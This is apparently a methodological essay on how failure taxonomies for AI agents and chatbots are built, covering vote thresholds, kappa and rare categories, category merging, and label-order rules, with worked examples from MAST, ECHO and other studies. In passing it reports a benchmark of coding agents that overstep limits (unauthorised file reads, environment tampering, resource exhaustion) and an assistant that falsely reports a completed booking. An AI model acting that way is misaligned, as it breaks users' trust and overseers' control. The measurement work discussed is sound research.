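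Short lists are also easier to act on. A company can put three problems on next month's plan and give each one to somebody, which is hard to do with 26. A short list works best when the failures in each category share a remedy. Those in "False statements" may not, since an assistant that invents policies needs access to the real policy, while one that falsely reports a completed booking needs to check the booking system.

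A taxonomy can also keep both narrow and broad categories. *Taxi* (2026) sorts small mistakes by agents that examine code for security flaws into 28 categories, grouped into four families. Software built the taxonomy in about eight minutes, so the extra detail took little time. Per 1,000 steps, Claude made fewer mistakes than Gemini 3 in three of the families, including wrong tool arguments (8.7 against 19.3), but more in the fourth, inefficient investigation (16.8 against 13.6). Merging all small mistakes into one category would have hidden that weakness.

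The lower level helps only if researchers publish it. They can also publish discarded codes, with counts and reasons. For the travel assistant, this would add one line: "another customer's data revealed, 2 cases, below the threshold".

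## Vote thresholds and minority judgments

When several coders read the same records, someone has to decide how many of them must report a problem before it counts. Suppose five people read a shopping chatbot's replies, and one thinks the bot pressures customers into buying. The team could vote on whether the label "pressures the customer" applies to a particular reply. If the team rejects the label there, the count for that category falls by one, and coders can still use the label for other replies. The team could also vote on whether the category belongs in the taxonomy at all. If the team rejects the category, nobody who works from the finished list can record the problem, however often it occurs.

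OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, voted on categories for its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Its contributors wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten over several rounds. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also analysed 7,714 incidents, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the results did not all match the vote. Few teams have incident data to check a vote against. In Delphi studies, where experts answer in rounds, whether a category is included often depends entirely on whether it reaches a set level of consensus.

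### Panel size and threshold

Suppose that a share $r$ of the people who could have been coders would report a certain harm. If the team picks $n$ of them at random and requires at least $t$ reports, the chance that the harm counts is

$$P(\text{counts}) = \sum_{k=t}^{n} \binom{n}{k} r^k (1-r)^{n-k}.$$

If 20% would report the harm, a panel of five has about a 6% chance of containing three or more people who do, and a 67% chance of containing at least one. The table shows the same harm with other panels and thresholds:

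| Coders | At least one report | At least two reports | More than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 9 | 87% | 56% | 2% |
| 15 | 96% | 83% | 0.4% |

Adding coders makes a harm that only a minority would report more likely to be included if the threshold stays at one or two coders, but less likely under majority rule. A majority vote estimates whether more than half of the population would report the harm, and the estimate is more accurate with a larger panel. If 60% would report it, the chance of a majority rises from 68% with five coders to 79% with 15, but if only 20% would, the chance falls as coders are added.

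Majority voting can exclude a minority judgment even when the panel is representative. If one in five people would report a harm, a panel of five coders that exactly mirrors the population includes one of them, and the other four always outvote that person.

### ECHO's limit of two harms per person

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, used a vote to anticipate the harms of AI systems early in their development. They used ChatGPT-4 to write ten short scenarios, five about disease diagnosis and five about hiring, each with a different flaw. In one, a company trains a hiring system mostly on men from elite universities. Annotators considered each scenario from the viewpoint of four parties, such as a patient or the system's developer, for a total of 40 combinations. The annotators were ChatGPT-4 and 251 students at two European universities, most of them in science and technology subjects.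 Between 14 and 19 annotators answered for each combination.

Annotators could choose at most two harms from a fixed list. The results included every harm that at least half the annotators chose. If no harm reached half, the results included the top-ranked harm and any others within five percentage points of it.

| Domain and party | Harm kept most often | Scenarios where it was kept | Scenarios where no harm reached half |
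|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: patient | Diminished health and well-being | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| Diagnosis: patient group | Stereotyping | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| Diagnosis: developer | Diminished health and well-being | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| Diagnosis: healthcare institution | Diminished health and well-being | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| Hiring: applicant | Opportunity loss | 5 of 5 | 2 |
| Hiring: applicant group | Demeaning | 4 of 5 | 3 |
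| Hiring: developer | Opportunity loss | 3 of 5 | 4 |
| Hiring: company | Opportunity loss | 5 of 5 | 0 |

In 13 of the 40 combinations, the result is the most popular answer but not a majority view. Whether the rule keeps a harm therefore depends on how many votes the other harms received. In one hiring scenario, 8 of 18 annotators named economic loss for the applicant, but the rule dropped it because 13 named opportunity loss. In another, stereotyping, demeaning and erasure each got only 6 of 18 votes for the applicant group, and the rule kept all three.

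The five-point margin is also hard to apply to panels this small. With 19 annotators, one vote is worth 5.3 points, so the margin, applied strictly, would admit only exact ties. The published results include some harms that are one vote behind in panels of 18 or 19, probably because the percentages were rounded first, but exclude harms one vote behind in a panel of 16.

The rule also assigns a harm to every combination, even when many annotators saw none. In one scenario, some clinics let a therapy chatbot make decisions alone. Asked about harm to the patient group, eight annotators chose stereotyping and seven chose "none", but the majority results show only stereotyping.

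The limit of two choices can also hide a harm that every annotator expects. Suppose all 18 annotators expect a biased hiring system to deprive an applicant of the job, confidence and income, and rank the harms in that order. Each names the first two, so economic loss gets no votes. A harm that a single annotator ranks first gets one vote and looks more important. Tantalaki and colleagues also publish the full counts, but these don't include third choices because the form had no room for them. The annotators made about 1.9 choices on average, so many of them would probably have named more than two if allowed.

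Tantalaki and colleagues set the limit to capture the most salient harms, reduce noise and keep the task manageable. These aims are sensible, and people who are allowed to select all nine categories often select too many. A pilot in which a few annotators rank every harm they expect would show how much the limit leaves out. The limit matters most for harms that follow from other harms, such as lost income after a lost job. Economic loss does not appear in the majority results for either domain.

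A second analysis in *ECHO* looks for harms that annotators chose unusually often for one flaw compared with the others. It restores economic loss in two hiring combinations. It also restores "technology-facilitated violence" against developers, which 2 of 17 annotators chose in the scenario about the elite-university hiring system. Tantalaki and colleagues say that some annotators chose this harm when the scenario depicted no violence, so dropping it under the majority rule was probably correct.

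### What a majority vote filters out

The main argument for majority rules is that they keep out categories that coders report wrongly. Suppose there are 50 such categories, and each of five coders has a 5% chance of reporting any given one. If one report is enough, about 11 of the 50 get into the taxonomy. If the team requires two reports, about one does, and a majority rule keeps out nearly all of them. But about three times in four, requiring two reports would also keep out a harm that 20% of people recognise.

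More coders make it easier to separate a minority harm from mistakes. If the taxonomy includes anything that at least four of 25 coders report, the harm has a 77% chance of being included and each mistake has a 3% chance. This still works only if the coders make their mistakes independently and the minority harm is more common than the mistakes.

Majorities are also good at finding correct answers. If five independent coders are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. This effect, described by Condorcet's jury theorem, applies to questions like whether an agent ran the tests. It is much less relevant to whether a reply is demeaning, because coders can disagree about that without anyone making a mistake.

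In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these kinds of disagreement. They used 350 chatbot conversations from DICES, each rated by 123 people, and fitted a simple set of rules to each person's ratings. Some people had rated a reply unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although the instructions asked only about the reply. A vote should remove those ratings. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The instructions didn't settle whether changing the subject was enough, so the team needed to clarify them.

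Judgments also differed between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly before moving on to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules for conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A majority vote treats all of these disagreements the same way it treats errors from misreading the instructions.

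The share of disagreement caused by carelessness probably varies a lot between datasets. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied social media posts that three people each had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on 48.7% of the posts used for training. They had also highlighted the words behind their decisions, which gives a partial test of whether they were paying attention. When the dispute was between hateful and offensive, 73% of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. These people seem to have noticed the same thing but drawn the line between hateful and offensive in different places. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that, with three labels per post, they can't rule out mistakes in any particular case.

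### Votes among language models

For language models, the weak point of the jury theorem is independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

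independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, when independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. "Right" here meant matching the most common answer from 100 people, so the test can't show whether the models would recognise a sound minority view.

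A small panel can still be better than one model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that combining models reduced bias in ratings of sentiment and toxicity. The second model brought the largest improvement, and models beyond the third added little.

The best threshold also depends on which mistakes the coders tend to make. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to check feedback that models had written on students' faulty programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject a piece of feedback, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in estimating how often a model's feedback was valid fell from 4.8%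 to 2.8%.

Jain and colleagues could pick four only because people had already labelled the output of six models, and the advantage may be smaller on new output. But the same principle probably applies to failure coding. If coders often overlook a failure and seldom invent one, a low threshold will be more accurate than requiring a majority. On TRAIL, too, a panel of four models agreed with the experts better when one model's report was enough than when two were required.

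### Keeping only what coders agree on

Some teams avoid a vote between two coders by using only the cases on which they agree. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, an audit published in September 2026, Ikeda and Ishikawa show how much this can change an estimate. They studied Lita, an AI companion that chatted with nine of their colleagues for about a month. Lita wrote 184 notes about itself, and its software was supposed to merge notes that made the same point. It never merged any, because it split text into words at the spaces and the notes were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words.

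Ikeda and Ishikawa had GPT-4o compare pairs of notes to find out how many a working version would have merged. Two members of the research team then labeled 100 of the pairs without seeing the model's answers. For each pair, the question was whether the second note was worth storing if the first was already stored. Coders face much the same question when they decide whether to merge two codes.

One person, coder A, called 36 of the pairs redundant. Coder B called 24 redundant, but they both chose only nine of the same pairs. If their answers had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been 8.6. They agreed on 58 pairs in total, mostly that both notes were worth keeping, and their kappa was 0.02. Ikeda and Ishikawa then used the human labels to correct GPT-4o's estimate:

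| Labels used for the correction | Pairs | Share of notes merged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o alone) | – | 25.5% | – |
| Pairs on which the coders agreed | 58 | 37.5% | 22.0% to 55.7% |
| Coder B | 100 | 52.2% | 39.1% to 60.9% |
| Coder A | 100 | 63.0% | 53.3% to 69.0% |

The estimate is a little over a third if both coders have to agree, and between half and three fifths if either coder's judgments are used alone. The difference comes mainly from redundant pairs that GPT-4o missed. Of the 60 sampled pairs that GPT-4o had labeled separate, coder A called 15 redundant and coder B called eight, but they agreed on only two. Removing the 19 pairs that only one coder called redundant leaves two misses in 41, or 4.9%, compared with 25% for coder A and 13.3% for coder B. GPT-4o labeled 93% of all the pairs it judged as separate, so a small change in this miss rate has a large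 effect on the estimate.

Using only agreed pairs assumes that the model is wrong as often on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. The intervals are wide, so chance may explain some of the gap. But the coders probably weren't answering at random, because each agreed with GPT-4o (kappa of 0.28 and 0.29) more than with the other coder. Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that the question, as they worded it, had no stable answer, and they don't treat any of the corrected figures as the true one.

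If these had been failure codes, requiring both coders to agree would have merged nine of the 100 pairs, and letting either coder decide would have merged 51. The same two coders could therefore have produced a longer or shorter taxonomy depending on the rule.

### Alternatives to a majority

The simplest alternative is to keep every coder's labels and publish the counts. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes a growing body of work that keeps the distribution of labels instead of reducing it to one answer. A study could then give two failure rates, one for cases that most coders reported and one for cases that any coder reported. Readers who need a single number can choose the threshold that suits their purpose.

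Researchers have also trained software to predict each coder's labels separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, pointed out that majority labels can be inconsistent when different people label different posts. If 40% of coders would call a phrase hateful, the majority of a random panel of three will do so about 35% of the time, so the same phrase can be labeled hateful in one post and acceptable in another. Individual coders are often more consistent than these majority labels.

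Their model had a shared part that learned from all the labels and a small separate part for each coder. On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 people, it predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained only on majority labels. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 59.5, against 57.3 for the other model. On six emotions in Reddit posts, it did better on two and worse on four, partly because some coders had labelled very few posts. It had a clearer advantage in predicting which posts people would disagree about.

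Later results are mixed as well. Muhumuza and colleagues tried a similar model on their posts. It was less overconfident about disputed posts than a standard model, but also less accurate on them, and the gap in accuracy between agreed and disputed posts grew from 22 to 28 points. The model averaged its predictions for all the coders, which can hide the minority views again. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) models clusters of coders who tend to agree, which should help when each person has labelled only a few items.

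These methods all need a fixed list of labels, so they can preserve a minority's view of whether a reply is hateful, but they can't restore a category that the team voted to remove.

A team could accept a category based on a single report if the evidence is good enough. Drug safety has a similar rule. *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders* explains that a safety signal can rest on one or more reports of a suspected reaction, provided the link is likely enough to justify checking. A signal is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction. Researchers who search a large database by statistics alone tend to be stricter. *Post-marketing safety evaluation of mirogabalin using the JADER database* required at least three reports of a specific reaction, as well as two statistical tests. The stricter rule makes sense because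 nobody may have read those reports, whereas a person has closely read a report that is accepted on its own.

In open coding, a coder who doesn't report a harm may have considered it and disagreed, or may never have noticed it, and counting reports treats both cases as votes against. A taxonomy team can avoid this by voting later. It could first collect every reported harm with the passage that supports it, then show each passage to all the coders. If they find that the chatbot never said what the report describes, the team can drop the category. If they agree on what it said but not on whether it was harmful, the team can keep the category and record the vote beside it.

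This takes more time than counting reports, and the first coder's description may influence the others. It also makes the list longer, but a team can mark such categories as provisional. If coders don't find a provisional category again in a large new sample, the team can remove it unless it is severe.

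## How the pursuit of agreement changes the categories

If the coders who test a codebook don't agree well enough, the team usually revises the categories and tests again, which makes the labels more consistent. But the usual measure of agreement penalizes disagreement much more in rare categories than in common ones, so a team that keeps editing until it reaches a target will tend to lose the rare ones.

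### How kappa treats a rare category

Two coders can agree on most records by chance, especially if both seldom use a label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of records on which the coders agree. $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each marked the same number of records but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to three or more coders, such as the two people and one language model in *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026). Krippendorff's alpha can also be used with missing labels and with ratings on a scale.

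Suppose two coders check 100 of the shopping chatbot's replies for two problems, one rare and one common:

| | Pressures the customer | Leaves out product details |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark it | 2 | 48 |
| Only coder A marks it | 2 | 2 |
| Only coder B marks it | 2 | 2 |
| Neither marks it | 94 | 48 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 92.3% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.92 |

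Each coder marks pressure in 4% of the replies, so by chance they would agree on $0.04^2 + 0.96^2$, or 92.3%, of them. Perfect agreement is only 7.7 percentage points higher, and four disagreements remove about half of that difference. For the common problem, the same four disagreements remove only 8% of the difference between chance and perfect agreement.

The low figure does reflect a real problem, because the coders agreed on only two of the six replies that either of them marked for pressure, compared with 48 of 52 for missing details. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) gives a real example, in which three language models labelled the same answers. They nearly always agreed on one label because almost no answer received it, but kappa was low because they didn't agree on which answers should receive it.

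However, kappa can also differ between two categories that coders recognise equally well. Suppose each coder notices 90% of true cases and wrongly marks 1% of the other records, independently of the other coder. Kappa is then 0.80 for a problem that occurs in half of the records and 0.57 for one that occurs in 2%.

When both coders mark the same share $p$ of the records and disagree on a share $D$, the formula becomes

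$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D}{2p(1-p)}.$$

This shows how many disagreements a category can have and still reach a kappa of 0.8:

| Share of records each coder marks | Disagreements allowed per 1,000 records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 20% | 64 |
| 10% | 36 |
| 4% | 15 |
| 1% | 4 |

Kappa is also unstable for rare categories. If coder B had marked one more of the replies that coder A marked for pressure, kappa would have risen from 0.48 to 0.65. The same change for missing details would have raised it from 0.92 to 0.94.

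### How a target removes categories

A team that wants a higher kappa can clarify a definition or train its coders, but merging categories is often quicker. Suppose each reply gets at most one label, and the coders sometimes confuse "pressures the customer" with a larger category, "misleads the customer". Both coders label 20 replies misleading and two pressuring. They disagree on four others, where each coder chooses misleading twice and pressuring twice. Kappa is 0.88 for misleading and 0.48 for pressuring. If the team merges the two categories into "manipulates the customer", the coders agree on all 26 replies and kappa is 1, even though they are no better at recognising pressure.

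Deleting categories can also raise average agreement. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with human annotators on four types of violation. Kappa was 0.85 for unauthorised file reads, 0.37 for breaches of instructions, −0.01 for tampering with the computing environment and −0.02 for exhausting its resources. The average was 0.30, but without the last two types it would have been 0.61, just above the minimum of 0.60 that many researchers use. The benchmark includes them anyway, which seems right, since an agent that changes system settings may do more damage than one that reads the wrong file.

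*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* puts the negative scores down mainly to the rarity of these violations, and says a few disagreements were enough to cause them. That explanation is a little generous to the judge. For two coders and a yes/no label, kappa is negative only if

$$(\text{only A}) \times (\text{only B}) > (\text{both}) \times (\text{neither}).$$

If the judge and the humans had agreed on even one violation, and neither had marked 90 other records, it would have taken about ten disagreements in each direction to push kappa below zero. Kappa was negative with only a few disagreements, so they can't have agreed on any violations. There may have been too few violations to tell whether the judge was bad at finding them, but the raw agreement would have hidden the question.

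Some texts set the target for agreement at 0.80, while the automated pipeline AdaMAST uses 0.75 and can merge codes to reach it. In Cemri and colleagues' study, four models first decide which errors to code, keeping only those that at least two models support, and then choose the codes. The study's kappa therefore can't measure how often only one model noticed an error.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used a lower cut-off of 0.5 for failures of AI agents. It recorded a failure in an individual run if just one annotator could point to concrete evidence of it, but it was stricter with whole categories. Of 18 categories, 12 reached 0.5 when people labelled the runs. Only six reached it in a later comparison between an LLM judge and the human labels, and the team put another six into "Others". Some failures that people could identify fairly consistently may therefore have lost their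 own categories because a model couldn't identify them.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affected agreement. For agents that ran out of time, one version gave a kappa of 0.48, just below the cut-off. A more elaborate version told the judge to rank timeouts above other failures, but the judge never chose the timeout category, and kappa fell to zero.

Some teams switch to a different measure. *RupeeBias* (2026) used prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, to check translations that its reviewers nearly always accepted. With $k$ possible labels,

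$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{kP_o - 1}{k-1}.$$

For a yes/no label, PABAK is $2P_o - 1$, which gives 0.92 for both of the chatbot's problems. It would also give 0.92 for two coders who each marked two replies but never the same one. PABAK removes the penalty for rarity but hides weak agreement on the few cases that matter. Publishing the four counts in the first table would avoid both drawbacks.

Using a different agreement measure does not necessarily preserve a rare category. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reported raw agreement because kappa can be low for rare labels even when annotators mostly agree. It still merged "inconsistent instruction" into "underspecified instruction", partly because the two overlapped and partly because the first accounted for only 0.11% of cases, which would be about 18 of the study's 16,118 records. The merged category is less helpful to someone who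 wants to fix the problem, because an agent has to ask which instruction to follow when instructions contradict each other but has to notice what is missing when they are incomplete.

A category that never occurs in the test sample can't fail an agreement test. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), no annotator marked any of the agent's replies as impolite. Raw agreement was therefore perfect, but Krippendorff's alpha was undefined because the labels didn't vary. These results don't show whether the annotators would recognise an impolite reply.

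### How MAST reached a kappa of 0.88

MAST, the list of 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail, went through several rounds of this kind of testing. Cemri and colleagues chose five systems and a set of tasks for variety, and collected about 150 traces averaging more than 15,000 lines each. Six expert annotators coded the traces without preset categories until further traces yielded no new insights, then grouped the codes into a draft list. The team excluded some common faults, such as repeated text, because a single language model can produce them too.

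Three annotators then used the draft to label five traces independently, and their average kappa was only 0.24. In one hard case from the paper, a supervisor agent tells a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent reads the documentation, which asks for a phone number, but uses the email address anyway and doesn't mention the problem. The login fails, and the supervisor never asks why. A coder could blame the phone agent for withholding information, the supervisor for not asking, or both.

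The three annotators discussed the five traces until they agreed on whether each failure mode was present, and they rewrote, split, merged, added and deleted modes as they did so. They then labelled five new traces with a kappa of 0.92 and another five with a kappa of 0.84. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of these last two rounds, so it is based on ten traces, although the paper's introduction gives 15.

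Using new traces in each round was good practice, because the annotators already knew the right answers for the old ones. But small samples can't test rare modes. By the formula for missed categories, a mode that occurs in 1% of traces would be absent from 15 random traces about 86% of the time. The rarest mode in MAST's first version, with six labels in 151 traces, had about a two-thirds chance of being absent from ten random traces. A high average kappa doesn't show that coders would agree on such a mode if they saw it.

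It also doesn't show what the team removed. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, a workshop abstract that apparently describes an earlier stage of the project, reports 18 modes in four groups. In the first full version of the paper, a diagram of the method shows 15 modes in three groups, but the results use 14.

Two names from the 15-mode list are missing from the final one. "Disruptive backtracking" may have become "loss of conversation history", but "inefficient sequential execution" has no obvious successor. The annotators may have disagreed about it, because a coder has to imagine a better way of doing the task before calling an agent inefficient. They may also have decided that an agent can be slow without failing. Other teams kept a similar category, including the experts who used "inefficient plan" for online shopping agents. The final list also gives incorrect verification checks their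 own category, while the earlier list grouped them with absent checks.

Cemri and colleagues then tested an LLM annotator, OpenAI's o1, against the human labels. It reached a kappa of 0.58 when given only the definitions and 0.77 when also given worked examples, though even with the examples it missed 23% of the failures that people had marked. The team used the setup with examples to label the remaining traces, so most of the labels behind the published percentages came from a model. A later version of the paper also reports a kappa of 0.79 on systems that were not used to build the list.

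### Why MAST's percentages changed

The three groups of failures have different shares in the first two versions of the paper:

| | First version (March 2025) | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 5 | 7 |
| Traces | 151 | About 200 |
| Specification and system design | 37.17% (142 labels) | 41.77% (251 labels) |
| Misalignment between agents | 31.41% (120 labels) | 36.94% (222 labels) |
| Verification and termination | 31.41% (120 labels) | 21.30% (128 labels) |

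The label counts are worked out from the percentages, which fit a total of 382 labels in the first version and 601 in the second. By these counts, verification lost no labels, and its share fell by a third because the other two groups grew so much.

Part of the change probably comes from the two added systems, because the mix of failures varied between systems in the first version. For instance, ChatDev, which simulates a software company, had fewer verification failures than failures of the other two kinds. The average trace also has more labels in the second version, about 3.0 compared with 2.5.

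But new traces can't be the whole explanation, because the rarest mode in the group about misalignment between agents fell from eight labels in the first version to one in the second. Adding traces can't remove labels. The researchers must also have relabelled or replaced some of the original traces, or changed what at least one mode covers.

These changes affect what a developer would conclude. In the first version, Cemri and colleagues cited the fairly even spread across the three groups as evidence that the taxonomy was robust. In the second, verification was clearly the smallest group, which would make it look like a lower priority. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) still gave the second version's shares as MAST's distribution in June 2026, after a third version had replaced them.

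All of these percentages are shares of labels, so they don't directly measure how many runs had a failure. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used MAST's definitions with a newer judge, but counted conversations rather than labels. About 88% of the conversations had at least one failure of specification or system design. The systems were different, so this figure doesn't contradict MAST's 37% or 42%, but someone who compared them directly would think the problem had doubled.

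### An unreliable category that the team kept

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, adapted MAST to study whether developers could repair failed runs. They ran three multi-agent systems on web tasks and had people label the 536 runs that failed. They used four categories based on MAST's most common patterns, and a run could have several:

| Category | Fleiss' kappa | Average agreement between two annotators |
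|---|---|---|
| Breaks a constraint of the task | 0.696 | 93.9% |
| Repeats itself or stops making progress | 0.374 | 79.2% |
| Leaves a problem in the run unresolved | 0.718 | 86.2% |
| Plan, action and outcome don't match | 0.688 | 88.4% |

Three annotators labelled every run separately. The paper's main text gives a kappa of 0.62 for the most important category in each run and leaves the individual results to an appendix, so someone who read only the main text would not know about the weak category.

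The kappa of 0.374 for repetition is more likely due to the category's definition than to its rarity. An agent that tries a failed step again may be stuck, or it may be making a sensible second attempt. The agreement figures imply that annotators marked repetition in about 21% of runs on average and a broken constraint in about 89%. The second split is more lopsided, so it should have lowered kappa more, yet the broken-constraint category scored 0.696.

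Luan and colleagues kept the category but added a rule that repetition counts only if the agent continues with its plan after it is clear from the trace that the plan can't work. One justified retry or a retry with new information doesn't count. If the agent leaves a problem unresolved without repeating itself, the run belongs in the third category.

Merging the second and third categories might have raised kappa, but it would have made the list less useful, because the researchers wanted each category to correspond to a repair. An agent that repeats itself needs to try something else, while one with an unresolved problem needs to deal with that problem before it continues. Under Harbor-Index's cut-off of 0.5, repetition would have gone into "Others".

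A fourth annotator, who could overrule the other three, then reviewed every run and added the repetition label to 86 runs where none of them had applied it. The final dataset has the label in 288 of the 536 runs (54%), which is surprising because the new rule sounds stricter than the original definition. The first three annotators may have overlooked repetition in long traces, or the fourth may have read the rule more broadly. The agreement figures cover only the first three, so it is unclear whether the rule made the labels more consistent or whether a fifth annotator would accept the 86 additions.

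The fourth annotator also removed 16 broken-constraint labels on which the other three had all agreed. Either the three were wrong in those 16 cases, or one person's review made a reliable category worse. Other researchers can at least check this using the published traces and original labels.

These figures don't reflect which failures the four categories leave out. None of the four comes from MAST's verification group, although that group's three modes made up 31% of the labels in MAST's first version. They averaged about 10% each, twice the average for the six modes about misalignment between agents. Luan and colleagues used several of those six. In the second version, the averages are much closer. Which failures counted as "most common" may therefore have depended on which version Luan and colleagues read.

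### Whether agreement is the right goal

Reflexive analysts, who treat a coder's perspective as part of the result, object to pursuing agreement at all. They argue that high agreement may show only that the coders have the same training or have learned to defer to one another. Repeated rounds of discussion can create that kind of agreement.

MAST gives this objection some support. Kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.92 after one round of discussion among the same three people. Their definitions had probably improved, but each person had also learned how the other two interpreted difficult cases. The LLM annotator, o1, had the definitions but hadn't taken part in the discussion, and it reached only 0.58 until it was also given examples. The written definitions therefore probably left out some of what the annotators had agreed on, although o1 may just have handled long traces poorly.

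These explanations could be separated by a test with new coders who receive only the codebook and do not talk to the people who wrote it. The test would be harder if the new coders also had a different background. All four annotators in the work by Luan and colleagues had backgrounds in software engineering.

McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, take a position between the two sides. They reviewed papers on human-computer interaction and collaborative work, and found that only about one in nine of the qualitative ones reported a measure of agreement between coders. They don't think every study needs one. If a researcher uses codes as a step towards an interpretation, a second person doesn't need to arrive at the same codes. But if the researcher counts the codes, or several people divide the records among themselves,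 other people have to be able to reproduce the labels.

The rate of repetition, for example, is 21% according to the first three annotators and 54% according to the fourth. If one team labeled its agent's behavior as the first three did and another team labeled its agent's behavior as the fourth did, the second agent would seem far more repetitive even if the two behaved identically. Valuing the annotators' different perspectives wouldn't help someone choose between the agents.

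This argument applies much more to counting, though, than to deciding whether a category belongs on the list. Developers can still learn what to look for from an unreliable category. For example, they could investigate every run that any annotator marked as repetitive, without publishing a repetition rate or using it to rank agents. Marking such categories as unsuitable for comparison would lose less information than moving them to "Others".

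Separate agreement figures for each category show which labels are less reliable. Zhu and colleagues published them for their medical taxonomy, where two experts labelled 330 cases. The average kappa was 0.76, but it was 0.88 for correct minority views suppressed by an incorrect consensus and only 0.65 for reasoning distorted by deference to authority, so people using the taxonomy know to be more careful with the second category. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of coding agents that reach the right code and still fail, reports agreement at three levels of detail. From the broadest level to the narrowest, kappa was 0.80, 0.71 and 0.68, and raw agreement fell from 90% to 77%. A reader can use the broad groups for comparisons and the narrower ones for diagnosis.

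When a category is rare, a team can test it on a sample that contains more cases of it. For "pressures the customer", the team could mix 50 replies suspected of pressure with 50 that look innocent, including some enthusiastic but honest sales talk, without telling the coders which are which. The two coders who got a kappa of 0.57 when a problem occurred in 2% of records would get 0.80 if half of the mixed sample had it. The higher figure measures how well they recognise pressure in that sample. In a random sample, where only 2% of replies have the problem, a fair number of the cases that even careful coders count will be false alarms.

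## One label or several: how assignment rules set failure rates

Coders can agree on what every category means and still find a failure that fits two of them. Suppose the travel-booking assistant books a flight twice, then tells the customer there is only one booking. That is both a booking error and a false statement. If the team allows only one label per failure, it needs a rule for such cases, and the rule affects the failure rates. Say that, of ten failures, four are only booking errors, three are only false statements and three are both. If coders check for booking errors first and stop at the first match, they record seven booking errors and three false statements. If they check for false statements first, they record four booking errors and six false statements.

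More generally, let $a$ be the share of failures that fit a category, and $b$ the share that fit both that category and at least one other. Then

$$a - b \le \text{reported share} \le a.$$

A category's rate depends on how early coders test for it. For booking errors, the rate is 70% if coders test for them first and 40% if they test for them last.

### Reversing the order of two tests

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured how much this matters in practice. Twelve language models answered maths word problems in eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable records, 1,546 of them wrong. A fixed LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read each answer and quoted any evidence of three kinds of failure:

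- **Compositional Collapse:** the model notices a required part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misapplies it.
- **Reasoning Drift:** the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that spreads through the rest.
- **Format Instability:** the answer breaks a required structure. This applied to only two of the problems.

A fourth category, Mismodeling, held everything else. The judge could find evidence for several failures in one answer, so software tested for Collapse first and assigned the first match. Under this rule, Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models.

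But 775 of the failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and in 761 of them the pair was Collapse and Drift. The definitions make this likely, because a model that notices a detail and later misapplies it has also started well and then gone wrong. When Beesetty tested for Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. These four show the range:

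| Model | Failures | Leading category, Collapse tested first | Leading category, Drift tested first | Failures with evidence for more than one category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64 | Collapse, 62.5% | Collapse, 51.6% | 10.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59 | Collapse, 66.1% | Drift, 54.2% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62 | Collapse, 50.0% | Drift, 77.4% | 38.7% |
| Neural-Chat-7b | 184 | Collapse, 90.2% | Drift, 73.9% | 72.3% |

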